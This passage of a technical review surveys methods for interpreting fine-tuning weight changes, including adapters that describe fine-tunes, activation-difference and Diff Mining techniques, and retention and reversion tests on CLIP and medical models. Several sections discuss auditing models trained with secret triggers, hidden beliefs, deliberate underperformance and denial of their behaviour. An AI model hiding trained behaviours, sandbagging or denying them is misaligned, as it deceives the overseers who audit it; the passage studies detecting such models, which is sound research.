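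5. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tune and ask the same question.

The base model already turns weight changes into behaviour when it runs, so the adapter only has to learn to describe that behaviour in words. Making the fine-tunes takes little compute for small models. For Qwen3-4B, each took about 29 seconds on one H100 GPU, or about 38 hours for all 4,660.

Goel and colleagues tested DIT on 100 new topics. A language model rated each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, "Jazz Education" scored 3 when the topic was "Jazz Documentaries". For comparison, they asked each fine-tune 20 ordinary questions and had another language model guess the topic from the responses. The table gives average scores for rank-1 updates, like those used to train the adapter, and for full fine-tunes.

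| Method | Qwen3-4B, rank 1 | Qwen3-4B, full | Gemma3-4B, rank 1 | Gemma3-4B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the topic, without DIT | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Ask 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Ask 20 questions, using the secret code | 4.73 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 4.68 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 2.75 | 4.82 | 4.58 |

DIT without the code did about as well as questioning the model with it, and its scores stayed high for LoRA updates of every rank up to 64. But on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, DIT's average fell to 2.75. Questioning with the code still scored 4.53, so the fine-tunes had learned the behaviour. DIT's answers tended to be either completely right or completely wrong, with 31% scoring 5 and 43% scoring 1. An analyst could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the model names a topic either way. Gemma3-4B's score fell only a little, and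 it is unclear why.

In a second experiment, each fine-tune was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, with no sentence resembling the headline itself. A new DIT adapter, trained on 8,760 such fine-tunes to recover the headline, scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Having the fine-tune write a story and then summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11. DIT's advantage was smaller than in the first experiment because the fine-tunes' output readily revealed what they had learned. Some of DIT's errors were fluent and specific. For a headline about a campaign to remove armed officers from schools, DIT produced one about a campaign to remove school uniforms.

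Neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. An analyst therefore needs a rough idea of the kind of change to expect before training an adapter.

### Hidden triggers

Goel and colleagues also trained DIT to report the secret code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 codes right on any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour, just as someone can read a program's possible outputs without knowing the password that produces them.

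The high scores for topics may also overstate how well DIT would describe a real backdoor. All the training fine-tunes had the same kind of trigger, so the adapter could have learned to imitate that trigger inside the network and then name whatever topic resulted. If any word could be a trigger, no single imitation would work for every fine-tune.

One experiment counts against this explanation. Its trigger was an invisible character that was absent from the adapter's training, yet DIT scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it in a random position. But the topics were less well hidden in the random-position fine-tunes, where asking 20 questions without the trigger scored 2.31. All of these fine-tunes also had the same simple behaviour, which was to mention a favourite topic. A harder test would vary the triggers and behaviours together.

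In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on about 600 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B with six kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful role-play and habits that appear only rarely. They also trained it to prefer accurate reports of these behaviours to invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had each learned a worrying behaviour and learned to deny it. An AI agent investigating these models found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, so its typical guess was right much less often than 59% of the time.

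False reports remained common. The adapter mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses on two models trained to underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% on models without this behaviour. The adapter can also report behaviours that the fine-tuning did not add. When Shenoy and colleagues put two behaviours into the base model before training an adapter on its fine-tunes, the adapter still reported them in 8% and 10% of responses. To identify what fine-tuning added, an analyst should therefore ask the base model the same questions with the adapter attached.

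Swadha and colleagues used a similar design to recover whole documents. They attached a trained "writer" to the model along with the LoRA update for a skill. Without any other information, the writer stated 38.7% of the original document's key instructions. But when the LoRA update came from training on good responses instead of the document itself, as is the case for most fine-tunes, trained writers recovered only 1% to 2%.

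All these methods describe a whole delta rather than a group within it. To describe a group, an analyst could try keeping only its weight changes (retention) and attaching the adapter to the resulting model. If the group consists of a few singular directions per matrix, those changes form a low-rank update, the kind DIT handles best. But Goel and colleagues tested DIT only on whole deltas, so its accuracy on part of a delta is unknown.

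### Activation differences on unrelated text

A label is more credible if a method that doesn't read the weights produces the same label. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through base and fine-tuned models. They averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They turned these averages into lists of related words, and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the lists included words such as "culinary", and the model wrote recipe-like text.

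The tests covered 33 fine-tunes of seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and most of the others had been trained on bad advice or taught to play a guessing game. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. A separate language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required roughly the right subject, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

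| Evidence given to the agent | Graded 2 or more | Graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

For ten of the fine-tunes, Minder and colleagues subtracted the original pretrained model's activations instead of the chat model's, and the agent did about as well. The difference then included all the changes from chat training, but the narrow fine-tuning still stood out.

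Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring baking. To test this, they trained models on 40,000 documents of false facts mixed with ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, even the smallest amount of ordinary text removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the effect. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

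This finding makes many tests of labelling methods less convincing, because researchers usually run them on narrow fine-tunes. A method could score well on these by detecting a constant lean towards one subject, which a typical released model would not have. Goel and colleagues' news experiment could have this problem, since all the training stories for a fine-tune expanded on the same headline. Their hidden-topic experiment is less likely to, because they penalised the models for changing their responses when the code was missing. A fairer test would plant the behaviour in a small share of a large, varied dataset and report how accuracy changes with that share.

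### Diff Mining

A fine-tune's trace may remain in the model's output scores even after it has faded from the average activations. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that the base and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token, typically at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears among them. In a baking fine-tune, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. The score for "Applied", which has no clear connection to baking, rose at 20,179 positions, by an average of 0.67.

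On versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on baking documents, this method gave more relevant words than activation differences did at every data mixture, up to two ordinary documents per baking document. GPT-5 agents also guessed the purpose of the fine-tune more accurately with these words.

*Diff Mining* separates several behaviours with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table M by a product WH in which no entry is negative. Each row of M is a position in a text, and each column is a token. Suppose the columns are "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and the rises in score at three positions are (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 1, 1). NMF can build these rows from two groups of tokens, a baking group (1, 1, 0, 0) and a programming group (0, 0, 1, 1). The first row is twice the baking group, the second is three times the programming group, and the third is the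 sum of the two groups. Because no entry is negative, one group cannot cancel part of another.

The researchers tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, and set NMF to produce five groups. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly fragments related to code. The other three contained pieces of words in capitals, lower-case word endings, and miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The capitals probably came from headings in the training documents. NMF separated the two subjects, but an analyst who assumed that every group was a skill would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned three more.

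*Diff Mining* also examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, which score a model's responses during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model had also learned to hide these beliefs. The most promoted tokens matched at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Other reference texts revealed other beliefs. Spanish text, for example, raised the scores of colour words.

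The matches are helpful leads, but the word "Kotlin" isn't enough to identify a belief about one particular feature of the language. The researchers also had the list of beliefs when they matched the words, and the list covers so many common subjects, including maths, technology and poetry, that some matches could be coincidental. Counting how many of the 52 beliefs match words from an unrelated fine-tune would show how many matches to expect by chance. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model with the same 52 beliefs, and their adapter reported 16 of them. Beliefs that both methods found independently would have the strongest support.

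### Why a random group gets a name

People and language models are good at finding something in common among texts, even texts chosen at random. Suppose a labeller reads ten random texts and could notice any of 100 themes, each of which occurs independently in a fifth of all texts. A particular theme has a 3.3% chance of appearing in at least five of the ten, but the chance that at least one of the 100 themes does so is 96%. The labeller will therefore nearly always find a theme that fits at least half the texts, and can easily dismiss the rest as noise.

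Swadha and colleagues found a related problem with a writer model that received an encoded version of the LoRA update, along with keywords and instructions retrieved using that update. Its documents stated 22.7% of the original's key instructions, and 22.5% when the researchers substituted another skill's update. The content apparently came from the retrieved text rather than the encoded weights. Without this control, the documents would have suggested that the model could read the weights.

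### A blind test

A useful label should predict evidence that the labeller has not seen, and do so better than labels for random groups. For directions, the test could work as follows:

1. For each direction, collect the 40 texts that activate it most, after removing near-duplicates, and split them at random into two halves.
2. Do the same for 99 random directions. To make one, take the base model's activations at two random tokens and subtract one from the other.
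3. Mix the real and random directions together. Have a labeller write a label for each from one half of its texts, without knowing which directions are real or what the fine-tuning was for.
4. Pair each of the 20 unseen texts with an ordinary text of similar length. Have a different person or model choose the text in each pair that fits the label better.
5. Compare the number of correct choices for each real direction with the numbers for the random ones.

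The recipe in step 2 comes from Minder and colleagues, who needed random directions for a different experiment. They point out that a completely random vector may lie in a part of the activation space that the model hardly uses, which would make it too easy a baseline to beat.

Suppose the label for a real direction gets 17 of the 20 pairs right. Guessing would do this well only about 0.1% of the time, so the label describes something the texts share. But if 12 of the 99 random directions also score at least 17, the p-value is 13/100, or 0.13. Many directions in a language model respond to recognisable kinds of text, including directions that fine-tuning never changed, so even an accurate label may give little reason to think the direction is special. An analyst who tests many real directions also needs more random ones, or some real directions will outscore all of them by luck.

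Swapping labels between real groups exposes labels that are too broad, such as "helpful conversation", which would fit almost any group in a chat model. Swadha and colleagues' best writer passed a similar test, with its score falling from 43.7% to 1.3% when they attached another skill's update. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge, since a second judge gave the same documents 61.5% instead of 43.7%.

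Even a label that passes may describe something the base model already did. To check, the analyst can write new prompts to which the label should apply, collect a response from each model, and have a judge pick out the fine-tuned model's response using only the label. Someone who knew only the general purpose of the fine-tune should often pick wrongly on these prompts. Swadha and colleagues had an agent compare a base model with its fine-tune on simulated household tasks and write instructions that recovered 58% to 71% of the fine-tune's improvement. But where a fine-tune's behaviour was easy to guess, a procedure that improved its instructions by trial and error, without access to the fine-tune, did just as well.

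## Testing whether a group of weights carries the behaviour

An accurate label describes what a group of weight changes responds to or promotes, but the model might behave the same way without the group. The analyst can test this by keeping only the group's changes (retention) or undoing only those changes (reversion). An analyst who runs just one of these tests can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

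### Why the two tests can disagree

Let θ₀ be the base weights, Δθ the whole delta, and Δ_C the delta with every entry outside group C set to zero. If A is a score such as accuracy, then

reversion cost = A(θ₀ + Δθ) − A(θ₀ + Δθ − Δ_C)

retention recovery = [A(θ₀ + Δ_C) − A(θ₀)] / [A(θ₀ + Δθ) − A(θ₀)].

The drop is how far the fine-tuned model's score falls without the group. The recovery is the share of the fine-tuning gain that the group produces when it is the only change to the base model.

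Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, and the delta has two components, X and Y. The results for X depend on how the components combine:

| How X and Y combine | Accuracy without X | Cost of reverting X | Accuracy with only X | Recovery from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 80% | 0 points | 80% | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 20% | 60 points | 20% | 0 |
| Their effects add up (X 40 points, Y 20) | 40% | 40 points | 60% | 0.67 |

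If either X or Y is enough to produce the gain, reverting X loses none of it because Y remains, while keeping only X recovers all of it. An analyst who ran only the reversion test would think X did nothing. If both are necessary, keeping only X recovers none of the gain, so an analyst who ran only the retention test would make the same mistake.

When the delta consists of only two components, X and Y, keeping only X produces the same model as reverting Y. With more components, the two edits differ because keeping only X reverts every other component, not just Y.

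The choice of metric can also make the tests disagree. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer gets the highest score, whereas the margin measures how far the correct answer is ahead of the best wrong one. Suppose the base model's margin on some question is −1, and X and Y each add 2. The margin is 3 with both components and 1 with either alone, which is still enough for a correct answer. Reverting X therefore loses no accuracy, even though keeping only X recovers all of the gain. Measured by margin, the tests agree, because reverting X loses half the gain and keeping only X recovers half.

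### Five fine-tunes of CLIP

Liao and colleagues ran both tests on the chart model described earlier and on four other fine-tunes of CLIP. Two of these classified flowers, one of them based on a smaller version of CLIP. The other two classified aircraft and types of land in satellite images. In the table, "attention" means the value and output matrices, which determine what each head writes to the token vectors.

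| Fine-tune | Accuracy before and after | Cost of reverting attention | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from attention alone | Recovery from MLP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.808 | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.547 | 0.862 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% → 97.7% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.869 | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 6.1 | 12.7 | 0.428 | 0.682 |
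| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 69.7% → 97.4% | 3.0 | 12.4 | 0.438 | 0.808 |

The two recoveries add up to more than 1 for every model, so the attention and MLP updates must be able to produce some of the same improvement. Liao and colleagues had predicted that attention updates alone would recover at most a quarter of the gain, but all five results contradicted this.

They also checked whether the two sets of updates corrected the same mistakes. On charts, 79% of the images that the base model got wrong were corrected both by attention updates alone and by MLP updates alone. On aircraft, the figure was 25%. Some overlap would occur by chance, and images that are easy for any improved model would add to it. The measured overlap was 1.8 to 11.4 percentage points higher than if the two sets had corrected images independently.

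Much of the disagreement between the two tests on charts probably arises because accuracy was already near its limit. The tests agree more closely when measured by margin. Reverting the attention updates left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06. The base model got most charts wrong, so its average margin was presumably negative and fine-tuning raised the margin by more than 7.58. The reversion therefore removed at most about a fifth of that gain. Keeping only the attention updates recovered 28% of the gain in margin, compared with 81% for accuracy.

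The disagreement also appears in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answer. On charts, reverting the attention updates had no clear effect on the loss, while keeping only those updates recovered 75% of the improvement. But cross-entropy loss also levels off once the model is confident. With two possible answers, raising the margin from 6.06 to 7.58 lowers the loss by only about 0.002. An analyst should therefore report margins as well as accuracy and loss.

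The two edits also treated the attention output bias (a fixed vector that the layer adds) differently. Reverting the attention updates left this bias at its fine-tuned value, but the retention test counted it as part of those updates. The difference probably had little effect, since returning all the biases to their base values in the chart retention test lowered accuracy only from 82.2% to 81.9%.

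### Comparing a group with random weights

A random part of the delta of the same size might recover just as much of the behaviour, so a high recovery doesn't show that a group is special. The attention value and output matrices contain a sixth of the weights in each layer's attention and MLP matrices. Liao and colleagues therefore kept a random sixth of the delta's entries in each layer, reverted the rest, and repeated this with ten random selections. They removed all bias changes from both sides of the comparison.

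| Fine-tune | Loss improvement recovered by attention | Recovered by a random sixth, average |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.745 | 0.555 |
| Flowers | 0.629 | 0.344 |
| Satellite images | 0.820 | 0.609 |
| Aircraft | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 0.484 | 0.260 |

The attention updates beat every random selection for every model. But the random selections recovered more than a quarter of the improvement in each case, and more than half on charts and satellite images. Keeping each entry with probability one-sixth gives, on average, the whole delta at one-sixth strength, plus noise. A random selection therefore contains a weak version of every pattern in the delta. This also helps explain why the ten selections differed so little, by at most 0.003 for any model.

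This control matched the number of weights but not the size of their changes. If the attention weights changed more than average, that could explain some of their advantage. A second control could scale the changes in each random selection to have the same total squared size as the attention updates.

### Reading and removing directions in CLIP

Liao and colleagues also tested whether directions with readable labels mattered to the model. They labelled directions as follows:

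1. For each attention head, multiply the value and output matrices together in both models, and subtract the base model's product from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Take the two strongest output directions of the difference.
3. Convert each direction into the space that CLIP uses to compare images with text, using the final layers that fine-tuning left unchanged.
4. Approximate the direction with ten entries from a dictionary of text descriptions, choosing them one at a time so that each new entry matches what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

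For charts, the dictionary contained 1,076 general descriptions, 41 financial phrases and 21 competing descriptions for ambiguous phrases such as "head and shoulders", which can mean a chart pattern or a portrait. When the researchers added the competing descriptions and narrowed the financial phrases, the number of directions in the base model that appeared financial fell from four to one. The remaining direction matched a portrait more closely than the chart pattern.

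A direction counted as financial if at least one of its ten entries was a financial phrase and its largest absolute cosine with any financial phrase exceeded a threshold. The threshold was the 99.9th percentile of the same measure for 5,000 random directions. With two directions from each of 96 heads, about 0.2 would pass the threshold by chance. The chart model had 56 financial directions, spread over 41 heads. But the matches were weak, with cosines between 0.148 and 0.192 against a threshold of about 0.144, and they covered only eight of the 13 chart patterns.

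The fine-tune with generic captions is a better null comparison than random directions, which are easy to beat. It cut the number of heads with a financial direction from 41 to zero, but its training loss still fell from 0.527 to 0.037, so the model had apparently learned to tell the charts apart. Finding no readable direction therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

To test the effect of the labelled directions, the researchers removed the heads' output along them. In the full chart model, removing all 56 directions reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. But the labels failed a more specific test, which required that removing a concept's directions harm that concept at least twice as much as the others. None of the six concepts the researchers could test met this threshold.

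The effect was larger in the models that kept only their attention updates. The table compares the recovery lost from removing labelled directions with the recovery lost from removing random ones.

| Fine-tune | Extra recovery lost |
|---|---|
| Charts | 0.366 |
| Flowers | 0.081 |
| Satellite images | 0.736 |
| Aircraft | 0.102 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 0.177 |

Removing the labelled directions eliminated more than half of the recovery only for satellite images. The test also isolates the fine-tuning less precisely than these results suggest. In the chart model, the heads' output along the chosen directions was on average 28 times as large as the change fine-tuning had made there, so the edit removed mostly base-model weights. The random controls matched the number of directions removed from each head, but not the amount of base weight removed with them.

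For a single matrix, an analyst can avoid this problem by subtracting only the part of the delta along a direction *u*, which gives W(fine-tuned) − uuᵀΔW. This is harder for a whole attention head, because its effect depends on the product of two matrices that have both changed.

### Two medical models

Medical language models allow a broader test because anyone can download both the specialist and the model it came from. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* compares Gemma-3-4B-IT with MedGemma-4B-IT, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, MedGemma scored 8.45 percentage points higher than Gemma, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 4.53 points higher than Qwen.

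The researchers first checked that the part of the delta they planned to divide accounted for this gain. They edited the general models by adding only the changes to the attention and MLP matrices in the text-processing layers. This reproduced 0.974 of the gain for the Gemma pair and 1.183 for the Qwen pair, so the edited Qwen model answered about 15 more questions correctly than the specialist. Changes outside these matrices may have slightly reduced the specialist's score, but the difference could also be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen figure, 0.962 to 1.547, includes 1.

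They then kept the updates to one family of matrices at a time. The MLP updates looked much more important than the attention updates, but the MLP family is also far larger. In the Qwen pair, MLP blocks held 87.4% of the weights in these matrices and 87.8% of the update energy (the sum of the squared changes). In the Gemma pair, they held 83.3% of the weights and 65.0% of the energy.

The researchers compared each family with ten random sets of matrices, matched by the number of matrices, the number of weights or the update energy. They also tested a mixed family of all the attention matrices plus the down-projection from each MLP block. The table gives the share of the medical gain recovered. For the random sets, it gives the mean, with the standard deviation for Gemma and the range for Qwen.

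| Updates kept | Gemma pair | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| **All MLP matrices** | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.437 ± 0.077 | 0.680 (0.427–0.902) |
| Random, same number of weights | 0.814 ± 0.067 | 1.115 (1.024–1.195) |
| Random, same energy | 0.563 ± 0.100 | 1.098 (1.037–1.159) |
| **Attention and down-projections** | 0.510 | 0.841 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.703 ± 0.112 | 1.117 (1.061–1.256) |
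| Random, same number of weights | 0.417 ± 0.086 | 0.667 (0.476–0.817) |
| Random, same energy | 0.416 ± 0.151 | 0.660 (0.573–0.780) |

Random sets matched only on the number of matrices are a poor control for either family, because MLP matrices are much larger than attention matrices. In both pairs, MLP blocks have about 43% of the matrices but more than 80% of the weights. A random set with the same number of matrices would therefore contain only about half as many weights, so it's unsurprising that it did worse. The mixed family contains 71% of the matrices but only about 42% to 44% of the weights, so its random sets were larger and did better.

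Random sets with the same number of weights did at least as well as the MLP family. But for the Gemma pair, MLP blocks beat sets with the same energy, so the result depends on what the control matches. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* concludes that no family uniquely explains the medical gain.

However, these controls cannot rule out a special role for MLP blocks. Attention matrices hold only 12.6% of the weights in the Qwen pair, so at least 86% of the weights in any set as large as the MLP family must come from MLP blocks. The control therefore replaces only a small part of the MLP update with attention updates. A fairer test would divide the MLP blocks into smaller groups and compare each with random sets that barely overlap it.

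The mixed family did better than its size would suggest. In the Qwen pair, it beat all ten random sets with the same number of weights and all ten with the same energy. In the Gemma pair, it beat the average of each kind of random set, but by about one standard deviation or less. These results are worth following up, but ten random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. The differences also correspond to few questions, since the entire gain was about 153 questions for the Gemma pair and 82 for the Qwen pair. A difference of 0.1 in the Qwen column is about eight questions.

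Choosing the best of several strengths can also bias the comparison. The Gemma MLP update recovered 0.797 of the gain at 80% strength, compared with 0.699 at full strength. The researchers tested the random sets only at full strength, so the table uses full strength for both.

In the reversion tests, undoing the MLP updates left 0.359 of the medical gain in the Gemma pair and 0.293 in the Qwen pair. Undoing the attention updates left 0.699 and 0.756. Because the two families make up the whole of this delta, reverting attention should give the same result as keeping only the MLP updates. For Gemma, both figures are 0.699. For Qwen, reverting attention left 0.756, while keeping only the MLP updates gave 1.024, a difference of about 22 questions that the paper does not explain. Perhaps the Qwen reversions started from the complete specialist, including changes outside these matrices. Until someone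 resolves the discrepancy, the Qwen retention and reversion figures should not be compared directly.

The specialists had got worse on some non-medical subjects. In the Qwen pair, reverting the MLP updates undid nearly all of this loss but also removed most of the medical gain. A developer could not use this edit to repair the side effects while keeping the new skill.

### Transplanting single heads and neurons

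*Weight Patching* applies retention to much smaller components. The researchers copied the weights of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, then measured whether the base model moved closer to following an instruction. They mainly studied Llama-3.2-3B, but also tested larger Llama models and some models from other families.

Measuring this through the model's answers is difficult, because one neuron rarely changes a whole response. They therefore built a direction to represent each instruction, such as "write everything in capital letters":

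1. Give the instruction-tuned model a set of prompts, with and without the instruction.
2. Subtract the activations without the instruction from those with it, and average the differences.
3. Repeat this at each layer, and choose the layer where adding the average to the base model's activations best makes it follow the instruction.

If F measures how closely a model's activations match that direction, the score for component *c* is

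[F(base with *c* transplanted) − F(base)] / [F(instruction-tuned) − F(base)].

This has the same form as retention recovery, with an internal measurement in place of accuracy.

Testing every neuron this way would take about 25 hours for the 3-billion-weight model and 20 days for a 13-billion-weight one on three consumer graphics cards. The researchers therefore estimated most scores from gradients. For example, if a small increase in one weight raises F at a rate of 2, and fine-tuning increased that weight by 0.03, its estimated contribution is 0.06. Adding up these contributions for each neuron took between 5 and 28 seconds per model. For the smallest model, the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by 80% with those from the full test, but for the largest the overlap was only 49%. Researchers can use such estimates to choose candidate neurons, but they still need the transplant to test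 them.

Activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one model to the other instead of its weights, gave different results. It mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to pick out neurons in early layers. For the instruction to use capitals, disabling a few of these heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

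This fits the case where both components are necessary. The heads may pass on a signal that earlier neurons create, so transplanting the heads alone gives them nothing to pass on. To check this, the researchers traced which neurons supplied the most important heads. In the 3-billion-weight model, the neurons supplying each of the top 20 heads overlapped by 35% on average with those that weight patching had found directly. For the best-matching head, the overlap was 54%, averaged over six instructions.

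The method may be biased towards neurons. It transplants only a head's query and output weights, because several heads often share the same key and value weights. It therefore attributes nothing to changes in the value matrices, even though the value and output matrices together recovered much of the gain in CLIP. Testing one component at a time can also miss neurons that work only in combination.

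The evidence covers six kinds of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of automatically checkable instructions. The researchers excluded its other tasks because their directions were too weak to use. For the six, transplanting the top 5% of heads and neurons together restored a substantial part of the model's ability to follow the instructions, so the results hold for instruction-following as well as for the internal score.

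### A patch that stopped a model from looping

Even when a weight change clearly raises a test score, the model may not have gained the skill the test seems to measure. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a public patch for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Another language model had designed the patch by inspecting the network and editing its weights without training. The patch changes 130,188 values in two MLP down-projections.

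The researchers tested the patch on two spatial tasks. One gives the map coordinates of an observer and a landmark, and asks whether the landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. The other, StepGame, requires combining several statements about relative positions. The researchers also randomly rearranged the patch's entries within each of the two matrices to check whether any change of this size would help.

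| Model | Observer task, correct out of 128 | StepGame, correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| With the patch | 28.3 | 67.3 |
| With the shuffled patch, two tries | 1 and 3 | 39 and 40 |
| Most common answer every time | 32 | 38 |

The shuffled patches contained exactly the same changes in value but had almost no effect, so the arrangement of the changes mattered. Shuffling is usually too easy a control for a trained delta to beat, but it was informative here because the base model's failures were almost entirely due to looping until it ran out of space to answer. A random disturbance might have broken the loops, but the shuffled patches did not.

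But the patch probably did not add any spatial skill. With it, the model scored slightly lower on the observer task than it would have by always giving the most common answer. When the researchers turned off the base model's separate thinking mode and asked it to reason in its visible answer, it rarely looped and scored 38.0 on the observer task. It scored 51.0 on StepGame, which is above guessing but below the patched model's score. This suggests most of the patch's benefit came from letting the model finish computations it could already perform.

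A test on distance questions supports this explanation. The base model got 13 of 128 right in thinking mode and 123 when it reasoned in its visible answer. The patched model got 120 right in thinking mode. An analyst who tested only distance questions in thinking mode could easily have concluded that the patch taught the model to compare distances.

### New mechanisms and strengthened ones

Fine-tuning can improve a behaviour by adding a new mechanism or by strengthening one that the base model already has. For example, doubling the output of two existing heads in Llama-3.2-1B raised its average accuracy on four tasks. When fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism, the delta contains only the adjustment, and most of the weights that perform the task are in the base model.

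The clearest evidence comes from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The answer should be Rebecca, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that produce this answer. Some detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

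Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such sentences and searched for the responsible heads again. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, rose from 3.55 before fine-tuning to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after 100.

The researchers found that existing heads performed their old functions more strongly and other heads began to perform the same kinds of function, but they found no new kind of mechanism. Even the heads that work against the correct name became stronger. One head that was normally only a backup became an ordinary name mover. The newly involved heads contributed only about 2.2 to the score difference after three passes and 0.4 after 100 passes.

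Bad training data changed the same parts of the network. When the researchers trained the model to repeat the wrong name, the name mover heads began to favour that name. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism. The researchers saw a similar pattern on a second task, which requires choosing a larger number. They also cite Prakash and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning on code, maths and instructions strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking objects.

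These results come from tasks the base model could already do, which makes it more likely that fine-tuning strengthened an existing ability. They don't show what happens when the base model has no detectable ability. Yang and colleagues came closer to that case when they trained adapters on worked solutions to the spatial tasks. The base model had done little better than guessing on the observer task, even when it finished its answers, and a LoRA adapter raised its score to 120 out of 128. Another adapter, with rank 1 and starting from the patched model, reached 128.

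However, the adapters had learned a narrow procedure. Two further adapters, trained without some combinations of heading and answer, got only 50% and 33% of those combinations right. The main adapters also applied the StepGame procedure to distance questions, where their accuracy fell to between 0% and 2%. The procedure was new to the model, but it used steps such as subtraction that the model may already have known. Yang and colleagues did not trace which parts of the network performed the procedure, so it is unclear whether training built new components or combined old ones.

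Retention can't show whether fine-tuning added a new route or relies on an existing mechanism, because the base model's weights are still present and perform most of the computation. A more informative test would disable the existing mechanism in both the base and fine-tuned models. If the fine-tuned model still performs the task, fine-tuning has probably added another route. If both models fail, the new behaviour depends on the old mechanism.

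### An order for the tests

1. **Try to get the behaviour from the base model.** If a different prompt or reasoning mode produces it, the fine-tuning probably made an existing ability easier to use.
2. **Keep the whole part of the delta under study.** If this recovers nearly all of the gain, a search within it makes sense. If not, the behaviour also depends on changes outside it.
3. **Choose the group and the scores in advance.** Use different examples for choosing the group and for testing it, and include a score that does not level off, such as the margin.
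4. **Run retention and reversion on exactly the same weights.** Treat biases and normalisation weights the same way in both edits.
5. **Compare the group with matched random controls.** Match the number of weights in each layer, then run a separate comparison that matches the squared size of the changes. If the group wins against 19 random sets, the p-value is 0.05. A group that contains most of the delta has to be divided first.
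6. **Test unrelated tasks.** If removing the group harms them just as much, the edit may have damaged the model generally.

If the group beats its controls, the combination of results determines what the analyst can claim:

| Recovery when kept | Cost when reverted | What the analyst can say |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The group can produce most of the gain, and the other changes cannot fully replace it |
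| High | Low | The group can produce most of the gain, but so can other changes, so removing it would not remove the behaviour |
| Low | High | The behaviour needs the group, but the group works only together with other changes |
| Low | Low | These tests found no important role for the group |

A group can still matter if both results are low. Suppose a delta has three groups and any two of them are enough to produce the behaviour. Reverting one group leaves the behaviour intact, and keeping only one recovers none of it, so each group looks irrelevant. Testing pairs would reveal their role. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since a 32-layer model has more than four billion combinations of layers alone, but an analyst can at least test pairs of the groups that seem most likely to work together.
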